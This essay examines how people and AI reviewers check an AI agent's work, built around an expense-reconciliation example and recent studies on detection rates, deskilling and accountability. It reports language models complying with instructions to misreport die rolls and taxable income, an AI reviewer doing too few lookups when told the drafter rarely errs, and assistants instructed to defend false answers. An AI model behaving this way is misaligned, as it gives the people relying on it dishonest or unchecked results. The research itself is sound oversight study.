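The same reasoning applies to deciding when to stop reviewing an agent altogether. Lijo calculates that if review is worthwhile above an error rate of 0.85%, a person must audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the agent's rate is below that threshold. For a monthly job, that would take 29 years. The officer could reach 352 sooner by counting individual lines, but errors in one workbook tend to share a cause, so 352 correct lines are much weaker evidence than 352 correct workbooks.

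### AI reviewers

A second AI can check every line without getting tired. Suppose it catches 60% of flaws and the officer catches 39%. If they catch flaws independently of each other, together they catch about 76%, and the total time for delegating falls from 198 minutes to 158. If the AI catches everything the officer would have caught, the combined rate is 60% and the total time is 175 minutes.

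The same overlap can occur between the agent that did the work and the AI that reviews it. Two copies of one model could both misread the date on the New York hotel bill and agree on the wrong match. In *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed*, Lee (2026) warns of these shared blind spots and suggests trying a different model as the reviewer, but doesn't promise a better result. Models from different companies may still share errors if they learned from similar data. Giving the reviewer different evidence, such as the bank's own transaction dates, may help more than changing the model.

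AI reviewers also create work. In an example from Lee, whose company sells software for managing coding agents, a reviewer raises ten points and only three lead to useful corrections. A person still has to read the other seven. At three minutes each, that adds 21 minutes to the review, which cancels more than half of the 40-minute gain in the better case above.

Lijo tested how an AI reviewer decides what to check. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that each contained nine figures from company accounts. Some briefs had one planted error, and the reviewer could look up any figure in the original filing. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When the prompt said the rate was 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer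 lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the problem was how little it checked. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then looked up nothing. Lijo tested only one model, with costs written into its prompt, so other reviewers may behave differently. Still, the officer would do better to leave the agent's track record out of the instructions and require the reviewer to open every receipt.

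An AI review can also waste money. In another part of Lijo's experiment, a cheaper model wrote the drafts and Sonnet reviewed them. The drafts contained no errors for Sonnet to find, and the combination cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. The officer can test whether a reviewer is worth having by planting a few known errors in a copy of last month's workbook, including some that a previous agent made, and counting how many the reviewer finds.

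## How often people catch the errors

The expense calculation assumed that the officer catches 39% of flaws, a rate that comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, to each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In every task the agent wrote one function, such as one to total each member's charges and refunds.

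The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, silently defective in another and visibly broken in the third. Silently defective code passed the checks that participants had to run before handing in their work. Visibly broken code failed those checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

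Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Their success depended heavily on the defect:

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
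| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The 39% is therefore an average over six particular defects, and another six could have given a very different figure. In the expense calculation, the expected time for delegating is 198 minutes, compared with 240 for doing the job by hand. The expected time would rise to 231 minutes with a detection rate of 8% and fall to 159 with a rate of 75%.

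### Confidence and detection

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed the silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed it, so a manager who asked whether they were sure would learn very little from the answer. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, but their average confidence on the silently defective tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

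Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were somewhat more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally called themselves thorough didn't check more than others.

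Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on those where they missed it. They spent a larger share of that time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. These differences don't prove that slowing down helps people find defects, because repairing a defect and testing the repair also take time.

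More skilled programmers fixed far more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the defects than people who rarely did. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably separate successful reviews from failed ones.

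### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 reviews got before it succeeded or failed.

| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Participant tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
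| Participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Few people skipped the review. The most common failure was a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. A general check would probably miss the refund defect. Even a test with a cancelled charge would pass, because the function handled cancellations correctly. A charge of £50 followed by a refund of £50 would expose the defect, because the total should be zero.

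In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Once people had evidence of the defect in front of them, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases, so the hard part was working out what might be wrong. For the expense folder, a task-specific check would be to pick two taxi fares from the same day and confirm that their receipts aren't swapped, whereas confirming the total is a general check.

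### After a visible failure

In interviews with 12 regular AI users before the experiment, one recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some evidence that an obvious failure makes people check more carefully, but the effect may be brief. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after a visibly broken one, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%).

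If this finding holds up, it is a problem for people reviewing good agents, because most failures are followed by a run of correct work. But the 9% comes from only six people, and the 50% from twelve. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. However, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure in a round. That comparison is also hard to interpret, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

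### Reviewing an agent's work outside programming

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

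The agent had left a full record of its steps and screenshots, but participants found it long and repetitive. In the second study, 12 employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged finished answers to web research questions. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow it and still copy the wrong price. An officer could also accept a wrong result after reading that the agent had extracted the dates, converted the currencies and matched the amounts.

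Whether a result counted as an error sometimes depended on what the user wanted. One participant asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and decided that five was enough.

### How people check a chatbot's answers

People rarely open the sources behind an AI answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from a panel of users to study AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above some search results. Users clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Many of those searches were probably too trivial to check, so the figure doesn't show how often people check answers that matter to them.

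In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge whether answers from nine chat systems were accurate, so the students had a reason to check. Even with ChatGPT, whose references they engaged with most, they hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

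People who ignore a chatbot's links may still check its answer by searching for themselves. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked this with a browser extension in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. The chatbot's links made up about 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened. Yet 82 people consulted non-AI pages on all six questions, 54 on some, and 63 on none.

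Whether an answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. Checking depended most on the person, and people who trusted chatbots checked less. Participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm, enthusiastic style, although hardly anyone mentioned its tone afterwards.

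Opening a larger number of ordinary web pages didn't make people more accurate. This may be partly because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm them. The study may have missed some of the least careful users, because participants had to install the extension and the researchers excluded people who rushed through and agreed with every answer.

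Long conversations with an AI don't necessarily help people notice that it is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed two-option questions with an AI, on subjects such as physics and probability. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, some people had an assistant that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. The fifth conversation tested how far people still followed their assistant.

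When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and the researchers found the two equally persuasive. These conditions were harsh because students in a pretest got only 47% of the questions right, about the same as guessing, and because the always-wrong assistant was trying to defend false answers, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't do. But someone who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule may also know too little to check the answer and receive no prompt correction.

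### Comparing the two modes

Comparing the 48% with the 61% of silent defects that programmers missed doesn't show that people check chatbots better, because the tasks, the people and the kinds of error were all different.

A chat user might catch more errors, because a bad formula often fails as soon as the officer applies it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, describes how an agent can carry an unnoticed mistake into later steps. But a chat user may also miss a wrong answer. A false statement about reclaiming tax on tips produces no error message, and a fluent explanation may discourage the officer from looking it up.

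*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. In its spring 2025 experiment, 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot did the same type of programming task in both modes. They spent 40 minutes with Copilot, which answered questions in a chat panel and suggested code, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edited files and ran programs itself.

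Students solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Successful solutions took them 12.5 minutes with the agent, not counting the time the agent spent working alone, and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. Students seemed to understand the agent's output less well. Copilot's output was easier to understand for 55% of them, although this preference fell just short of statistical significance. One student said Copilot's bad code and errors had helped them follow what had changed.

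Chen and colleagues planted no errors, and some of the failures were tasks that students didn't finish in time. The results therefore allow only an indirect comparison of how many of the AI's mistakes people caught in each mode. They do show why the detection rate alone can't determine which mode is safer. Suppose an agent's workbook is flawed 30% of the time and the officer catches 39% of the flaws, so 18% of workbooks go out with an error. If working with a chatbot produced a flawed workbook half the time, the officer would have to catch 63% of the flaws to keep the error rate at 18%.

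### Does delegating erode the skill to review?

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation* describes a problem that arises when a machine takes over routine work. People then supervise the machine and have to step in when it fails, but they learned how to step in by doing the routine work, and now they do less of it. An officer who has matched receipts by hand for years knows that hotel charges often arrive two days late and in another currency. After several years of accepting an agent's workbooks, the officer may forget to look for this, and a new colleague may never learn it.

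The worry depends partly on whether skilled reviewers catch more errors, and the silent-defect experiment suggests that they do. It also depends on whether people who delegate lose their skills, but the evidence for that is weaker.

The best-known case, reviewed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that the detection of advanced growths hadn't fallen significantly. Because the study was observational, the drop could reflect a change in the patients rather than in the doctors' skill.

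Evidence about learning is somewhat stronger. According to *Brainrot* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied 52 novice software engineers and found that those with AI access were worse at reading code, debugging and understanding the concepts, especially if they used the AI passively. People need these skills to review an agent's code. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once that help was removed. People who found the puzzles hard may have asked for more help, but the researchers found that later performance depended more on how much reasoning people had done themselves than on how often they asked.

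*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. In a randomised experiment, people who had used an AI assistant later performed no measurably worse without it than a control group that had no AI. The assistant gave complete solutions only when people asked for them, and prompts to reflect on their own thinking made people less likely to hand over the whole problem. This is encouraging for chat, but less so for bounded delegation, in which people intend to hand over the whole problem.

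So far, the evidence that people learn less when AI does the work is stronger than the evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have. None of these studies followed reviewers of agents for years. In software, the evidence on experienced developers is mostly industry data and self-reports. For example, one person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described their own coding skills as "getting rusty". A finance team could reasonably have new staff reconcile a few months of accounts by hand before they review an agent's work, and have experienced staff occasionally reconcile a batch themselves.

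### What has improved detection

Feedback is among the best-supported ways to help people catch errors. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, telling people the right answer after each conversation made them far less likely to follow an assistant that was always wrong. In the silent-defect experiment, participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. They were no more likely to check beyond the required tests, but their checks were better targeted and they more often understood what they found. Every group saw its results, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

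The officer rarely gets such feedback, because nobody reports errors that everyone missed. A colleague could provide it by planting errors for the officer to find, as the officer might do to test an AI reviewer, and then showing the officer which ones they missed. These experiments didn't test that method over months of office work.

Showing people evidence that could count against the answer also helps. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with prepared AI answers. Adding an explanation made people more likely to rely on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. They also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. So asking an AI to "explain your reasoning" may make a wrong answer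 more convincing, unless the explanation gives the reader something to check.

Software can point out the contradiction directly. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a tool that compares a chatbot's statements about a dataset with the data, highlighting supporting data in blue and conflicts in red. In an experiment with correct statements, people tended to rate the statements as more accurate when they saw the supporting data than when they saw no explanation. This result doesn't show whether the tool helps people catch wrong statements. For expenses, a similar tool could put the amount on the receipt next to the amount in the ledger and mark the difference.

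Labels that state how confident the AI is have helped less. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence labels and source indicators on 5,151 people. Both had small effects on how people saw an answer, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct. In interviews, people disagreed about what "confidence" meant. One interviewee thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to.

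Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished run. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, which may account for part of the difference.

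The researchers then built the requirements and assumptions into a full review screen and tested it against the ordinary one with 12 new people. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either screen, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct ones. Participants found errors faster with the new screen, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error with the new screen, they were more confident in the wrong answer, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

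Green check marks may be part of the reason, because the new screen marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record did, even if the record was wrong. A list of assumptions partly avoids this problem by giving the reviewer specific choices to question. If the agent lists "matched receipts by date and amount", the officer can start by checking any receipts that have the same date and amount.

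## Who answers for the result within an organisation

Suppose the agent's workbook leads to a wrong payment. The category column still includes "reimburse employee", an option left over from before staff had company cards. The agent picks it for a £640 hotel bill because the receipt shows an employee's name, although the bill was already paid with a company card. A colleague of the finance officer reviews the workbook by opening 40 receipts at random, finds nothing wrong and accepts the workbook. The payroll software then reads the category column and pays the employee £640.

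"Who is responsible?" might mean who did the work, who caused the error, who is accountable or who should take the blame. The agent did the work. The error had several causes, including the agent's choice, the leftover category and a brief that didn't mention it. Accountability is the duty to explain a result, put it right and bear consequences for it. Blame is the fault people find with someone afterwards, and it can fall on a person who couldn't have prevented the error.

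If the officer had used a chatbot, the officer would be accountable for nearly all of this. The chatbot might have suggested the wrong category, but the officer would have read the suggestion, accepted it and typed it in. The company could share the accountability, for instance if it had told staff to rely on the chatbot for such questions, but everyone would still know to ask the officer first.

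With the agent, the duties can be split among four people:

| Role | In the expense job | Part in the wrong payment | What this person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the brief | Finance officer | Didn't mention that the card had paid for every line | The matching rules, and correcting them before next month |
| Person who set the permissions | IT administrator | Let an accepted workbook trigger payments with no further approval | What the agent and its output can affect |
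| Reviewer | Colleague in finance | Opened 40 receipts, none of them this one | Doing the agreed check and reporting what it covered |
| Owner of the system | Head of finance | Chose a process that relied on a small sample | The result as a whole: explaining the payment, recovering the £640, and deciding whether to keep using the agent |

Another company might divide these duties differently, and in a small firm the officer may hold all four roles. The agent has no row, even though it made the choice that went wrong, because it can't owe anyone an explanation or bear a consequence.

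### Delegating execution and keeping accountability

The usual view in management is that managers remain accountable for the tasks they delegate. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) applies this view to AI agents. The manager decides what result to ask for, how much authority to give, how to monitor progress and how to verify the output, so a failure by the delegate results partly from the manager's own decisions. The manager also decides whether to delegate at all, and Spinellis thinks managers should keep a task when they can't evaluate the result or when nobody could detect and correct a failure in time.

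Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after its managers neglected these duties and one of its traders, Nick Leeson, hid enormous losses. Leeson controlled both the trading and the back office that processed the trades, and the reporting lines didn't make clear who was supposed to supervise him. As Spinellis recounts, the inquiry faulted management for failing to understand the work, separate the two functions and act on warnings, not for delegating as such.

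Leeson also went to prison. The comparison with an AI agent doesn't hold here, because a human delegate is accountable alongside the manager. The central claim of *Who Produces?*, a preprint on AI and managerial work, is that AI takes over part of the production without taking over a matching part of the accountability. In Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) argues that a person has to be responsible for the process because a company can't fire software or give it a meaningful performance review.

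People may nevertheless feel less accountable for work an agent has done. If so, they may also check it less carefully, because people tend to examine things more closely when they expect others to evaluate their judgement.

### Calling the agent an employee

Some companies give their AI agents names, job titles and places on the organisational chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues studied how this affects the people who review the agents' work. Of the 1,261 finance and human resources managers they surveyed, 31% worked in organisations whose leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% in organisations that listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

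About a week later, the managers could take part in an experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors, which were budgets for finance managers and job descriptions for the others. Everyone in the same field received the same documents, and only the description of their origin varied:

- Managers in the "AI tool" group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool they had recently started using.
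- In the "AI employee" group, the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI system that had been the manager's direct report for six months and appeared on the department's chart.
- In the "human employee" group, they came from Alex, a person in the same position.

Of the 1,261 managers, 857 completed the experiment. Wiles and colleagues excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. They could measure accuracy only for the 713 who submitted reviewed documents.

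Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers who thought they had used a tool found 41% of the errors, and those reviewing ALEX-3's work found almost exactly the same share. Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed a similar share of silent defects, 39%, although the managers had a tight time limit.

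The "AI employee" label did seem to matter to managers whose organisations already listed agents on their charts. The last column below adds the label's estimated effect to the result for the "AI tool" group.

| Managers in organisations with agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Combined accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another review when this could carry a penalty | 50% | 72% |
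| Accountability they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The headline figures of 16% worse error catching and 44% more requests for review come from the first and third rows. Both are relative changes, and the 44% increase in requests for review equals 22 percentage points. The label "human employee" produced no comparable drop in accuracy.

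### Why one article gives 16% and another 18%

The 16% is the fall in a combined score called F1, which depends on recall (the share of the real errors that the manager flagged) and precision (the share of the flags that were real errors):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a document contains 20 errors and a manager flags ten items, seven of them correctly, precision is 70%, recall is 35% and F1 is about 0.47. Missing errors and flagging things that are right both lower the score.

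According to BCG's summary, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the same team (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues), reported that managers "identified 18% fewer errors". This figure probably refers to recall alone. In the March draft, recall fell by about 7 points from 37%, a relative drop of 19%, and a slightly different version of the analysis could explain the difference between 18% and 19%.

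A more important problem is that some reports leave out whom the figure applies to. The 18% applies only to managers at organisations with agents on their charts, who made up less than a quarter of those surveyed. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, reports it as though it held for everyone in the study.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

If the subgroup made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, it contained only about 190 managers, or roughly 60 per label. A result that appears in a small subgroup but not in the full sample could easily be due to chance, especially if researchers tried several ways of dividing the sample. Wiles and colleagues also divided the sample by AI use, industry and company size, and didn't find the same pattern. They present those tests as checks on the main result.

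It would help to know whether the researchers planned the organisational-chart comparison in advance. They registered the study beforehand, and the registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the outcomes and the groups used in the random assignment. Its public part doesn't mention organisational charts, and the full analysis plan is closed to the public, so outsiders can't check. The registration also places the experiment in January 2026, while the draft says January 2025.

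The statistical evidence is strongest for the requests for further review, weaker for accuracy, and weakest for the shift in accountability, which is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Even in the subgroup, managers reviewing ALEX-3's work assigned more accountability to themselves than to the AI.

The descriptions differed in more than the label. The tool was new, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, which could make a manager more willing to trust ALEX-3. The managers in the first group had also supposedly made the drafts themselves. The experiment therefore partly compares using an AI with delegating to one. This makes it more relevant to the finance officer but less conclusive about names and charts.

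Wiles interprets the extra requests for review as managers shifting responsibility to someone else. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," Wiles told Human Resources Director in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Another result in the draft complicates this interpretation. Managers gained reward tickets for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost tickets if they had caught more. In the subgroup, the "AI employee" label made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to choose correctly whether to request a review. They caught fewer errors but more often asked for help when they needed it. For an organisation, that is better than missing errors and signing off anyway, though it still takes a second reviewer's time.

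Rogelberg also says that the label increases people's fear for their jobs and lowers trust. The March draft reports these as correlations from the survey, and the experiment found no effect on job fears.

Wiles and colleagues propose a plausible explanation, though the size of the effect is uncertain. They describe a gap between the people or systems that managers hold responsible and those that can bear consequences. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." In another interview, described by Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a manager recalled people at work saying "Kevin made a mistake" about an agent called Kevin. People could say the same about the £640 hotel bill, and then nobody would have the job of recovering the money.

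Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, gives nearly the opposite advice, to treat agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. But Fuller also wants people to stay responsible for oversight and risk, so the two positions are closer than they look. A company can write down an agent's duties and test its work every month without naming it or expecting managers to sympathise with it. Kropp doesn't object to names or charts, provided the company manages the change in behaviour that may follow.

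### Broad goals and dishonest results

The person who sets the goal may also feel less responsible for how an agent reaches it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard measure of cheating. In each of ten rounds, participants privately saw a die roll and reported the result, earning from one cent for a reported 1 up to six cents for a reported 6. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways.

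| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for training the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie, but someone can also turn a dial towards profit and leave the machine to misreport the roll. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier, because people can profit without having to see themselves as dishonest.

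In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did showed nearly the same pattern. About half delegated whichever method was on offer, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the method let them stay vague. So people didn't seem to be delegating to the machine to avoid blame.

The 15% figure is easy to misapply to AI agents, because it comes from a setup where users set a dial with "profit" at one end. This practically let them choose how much to cheat, which few briefs do. The third study is closer to real delegation, because its 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. They classed about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules, although independent human raters put it at 40%. People didn't ask for detectably more cheating from machines than from human agents.

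The larger difference was in how human and AI agents responded. When four language models were instructed to cheat fully, three complied 98% of the time and the fourth, Llama 3.3, complied 79% of the time. Most human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. In a similar study, people reported income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of the requests to cheat fully. Across the two tasks, the human agents complied with about 25% to 40%.

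The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was a flat prohibition of the specific behaviour, added to the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well.

For the officer, the nearest equivalent would be a brief that asks for "as few exceptions as possible". If the agent made false matches to meet it, the officer could truthfully say that nobody had asked for them. It makes more sense to hold the officer accountable for any way of meeting the goal that they could reasonably have foreseen than to require an explicit order, which would protect people who write vague briefs. The officer can also add a specific prohibition, such as "never assign a receipt to a line it doesn't belong to".

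A human assistant might have objected to the request for fewer exceptions. Spinellis lists such objections among the safeguards lost when an agent does the work, because an agent is often unlikely to hesitate, raise an ethical concern or notice that a correct instruction makes no sense for the organisation. People therefore have to include a point in the process where someone can object, usually by assigning someone to review the result.

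### When the reviewer only absorbs the blame

The colleague who accepted the workbook did exactly what the process required, but a random sample of 40 receipts from 1,200 had only a 3% chance of including the hotel bill. The colleague is still the obvious person to blame for the £640, because their name is on the approval.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed several high-profile accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish notes that it can happen by accident or on purpose.

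This is a serious objection to the rule that people remain accountable. A company could satisfy the rule on paper by putting a reviewer's name on everything its agents produce, without making errors less likely.

The reviewer may not have enough time. If the company allows 45 minutes for the expense workbook, a reviewer who looks at every line has just over two seconds for each. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats how many agents one expert can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue, as a crucial question for anyone designing such a system. The paper doesn't give a number, which must vary with the task.

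The reviewer may also lack the knowledge to spot a mistake. The colleague might have opened the hotel receipt, seen that the amount matched, and not known that "reimburse employee" was obsolete. Or the reviewer may lack the power to refuse. If payroll closes at five and the head of finance has promised that expenses will go out today, a junior colleague can hardly send the workbook back because something feels wrong. In both cases, the reviewer has formal authority, which is the right to approve, but not real authority, which is effective control based on initiative and information. Wiles and colleagues cite this older distinction from economics.

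Named executives can be in the same position. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* argues that naming an owner for AI was the easy part and often achieves less than people assume. It cites a Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and HR leaders, in which 64% considered AI and decision-making very important to their current success but only 5% thought they were leading on it.

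Accountability should come with the means to exercise it. If a company wants the colleague to answer for wrong categories, it has to give them enough time to check the categories, a list of the valid ones and the right to reject the workbook without penalty. If it can't, it should hold the colleague accountable only for the sample and make someone who has the means accountable for the rest. That person is usually the system's owner, who can pay for a longer review, change the process or stop using the agent.

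One possible problem with this reply is that anyone who misses an error could later plead lack of time. It helps to look at when the reviewer complained. A reviewer who says before accepting the work that they checked only 40 of the 1,200 lines has given the owner a choice. One who signs for all 1,200 and mentions the sample only after the payment has misled the owner, unless it was unsafe to speak up.

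Being stricter with the owner is reasonable. Holding someone accountable for errors they didn't know about can be useful if it gives them a reason to improve the checks, and the head of finance controls the budget for that. The same pressure would mostly make the colleague anxious, or prone to passing everything on to another reviewer.

Dividing the duties too finely repeats the problem at Barings, where nobody clearly had the job of supervising Leeson. If the officer answers only for the brief, the administrator only for the permissions and the colleague only for the sample, each can show that they did their part while the employee keeps the £640. One person therefore has to answer for the whole result, including errors that none of the other roles covers.

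### Rules on who signs

Open-source software projects have had to decide in public who answers for an AI agent's work, because they accept code from strangers. The Linux kernel project already required contributors to add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code. Under its guidance on AI coding assistants, agents may not add that line. The person submitting the code must review it, sign it and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line records the AI's part.

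Fedora, a Linux distribution, adopted a similar policy in October 2025, under which the contributor counts as the author and is accountable for the whole contribution, whatever tool they used. In April 2024, Gentoo, another distribution, banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools. A ban avoids the question of who is accountable for an agent's work, but maintainers can't always tell when someone has broken the ban.

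The Linux and Fedora rules hold the submitter accountable, and the submitter usually has enough control to take on that responsibility. They chose to use the agent, can take as long as they like to check the code, and can decide not to send it. A maintainer can also reject the contribution. An employee whose manager assigns them a queue of agents' work to review has much less freedom. A company that copies the signature rule without these conditions may turn that employee into a crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little power to prevent.

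Companies have no common rule for who answers for an AI agent's work. Amir Wain, chief executive of the payments company i2c, told PYMNTS in *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* that there were no third-party audit frameworks for this yet, so "you have to set your own principles." Some have to do so quickly. PYMNTS reports that the cruise line Virgin Voyages went from 50 agents to more than 1,500 in four months.

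Wiles proposes that every agent have a human owner who answers for what it does wrong. The March draft adds minimum review standards for high-stakes decisions and a rule that first reviewers must still check carefully when they ask for a second review. These recommendations are sensible, but the experiment didn't test whether they help people catch errors.

The draft also gives an example of sign-off in a finance department, where an agent called Heath Ledger reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and can schedule routine ones for the next payment run. A human manager has to approve the payments before they go out. That control is better placed than the one in the expense job, where accepting a workbook was enough to trigger a payment. It would still fail if the manager approved a total of £38,000 without seeing the £640 item included in it.

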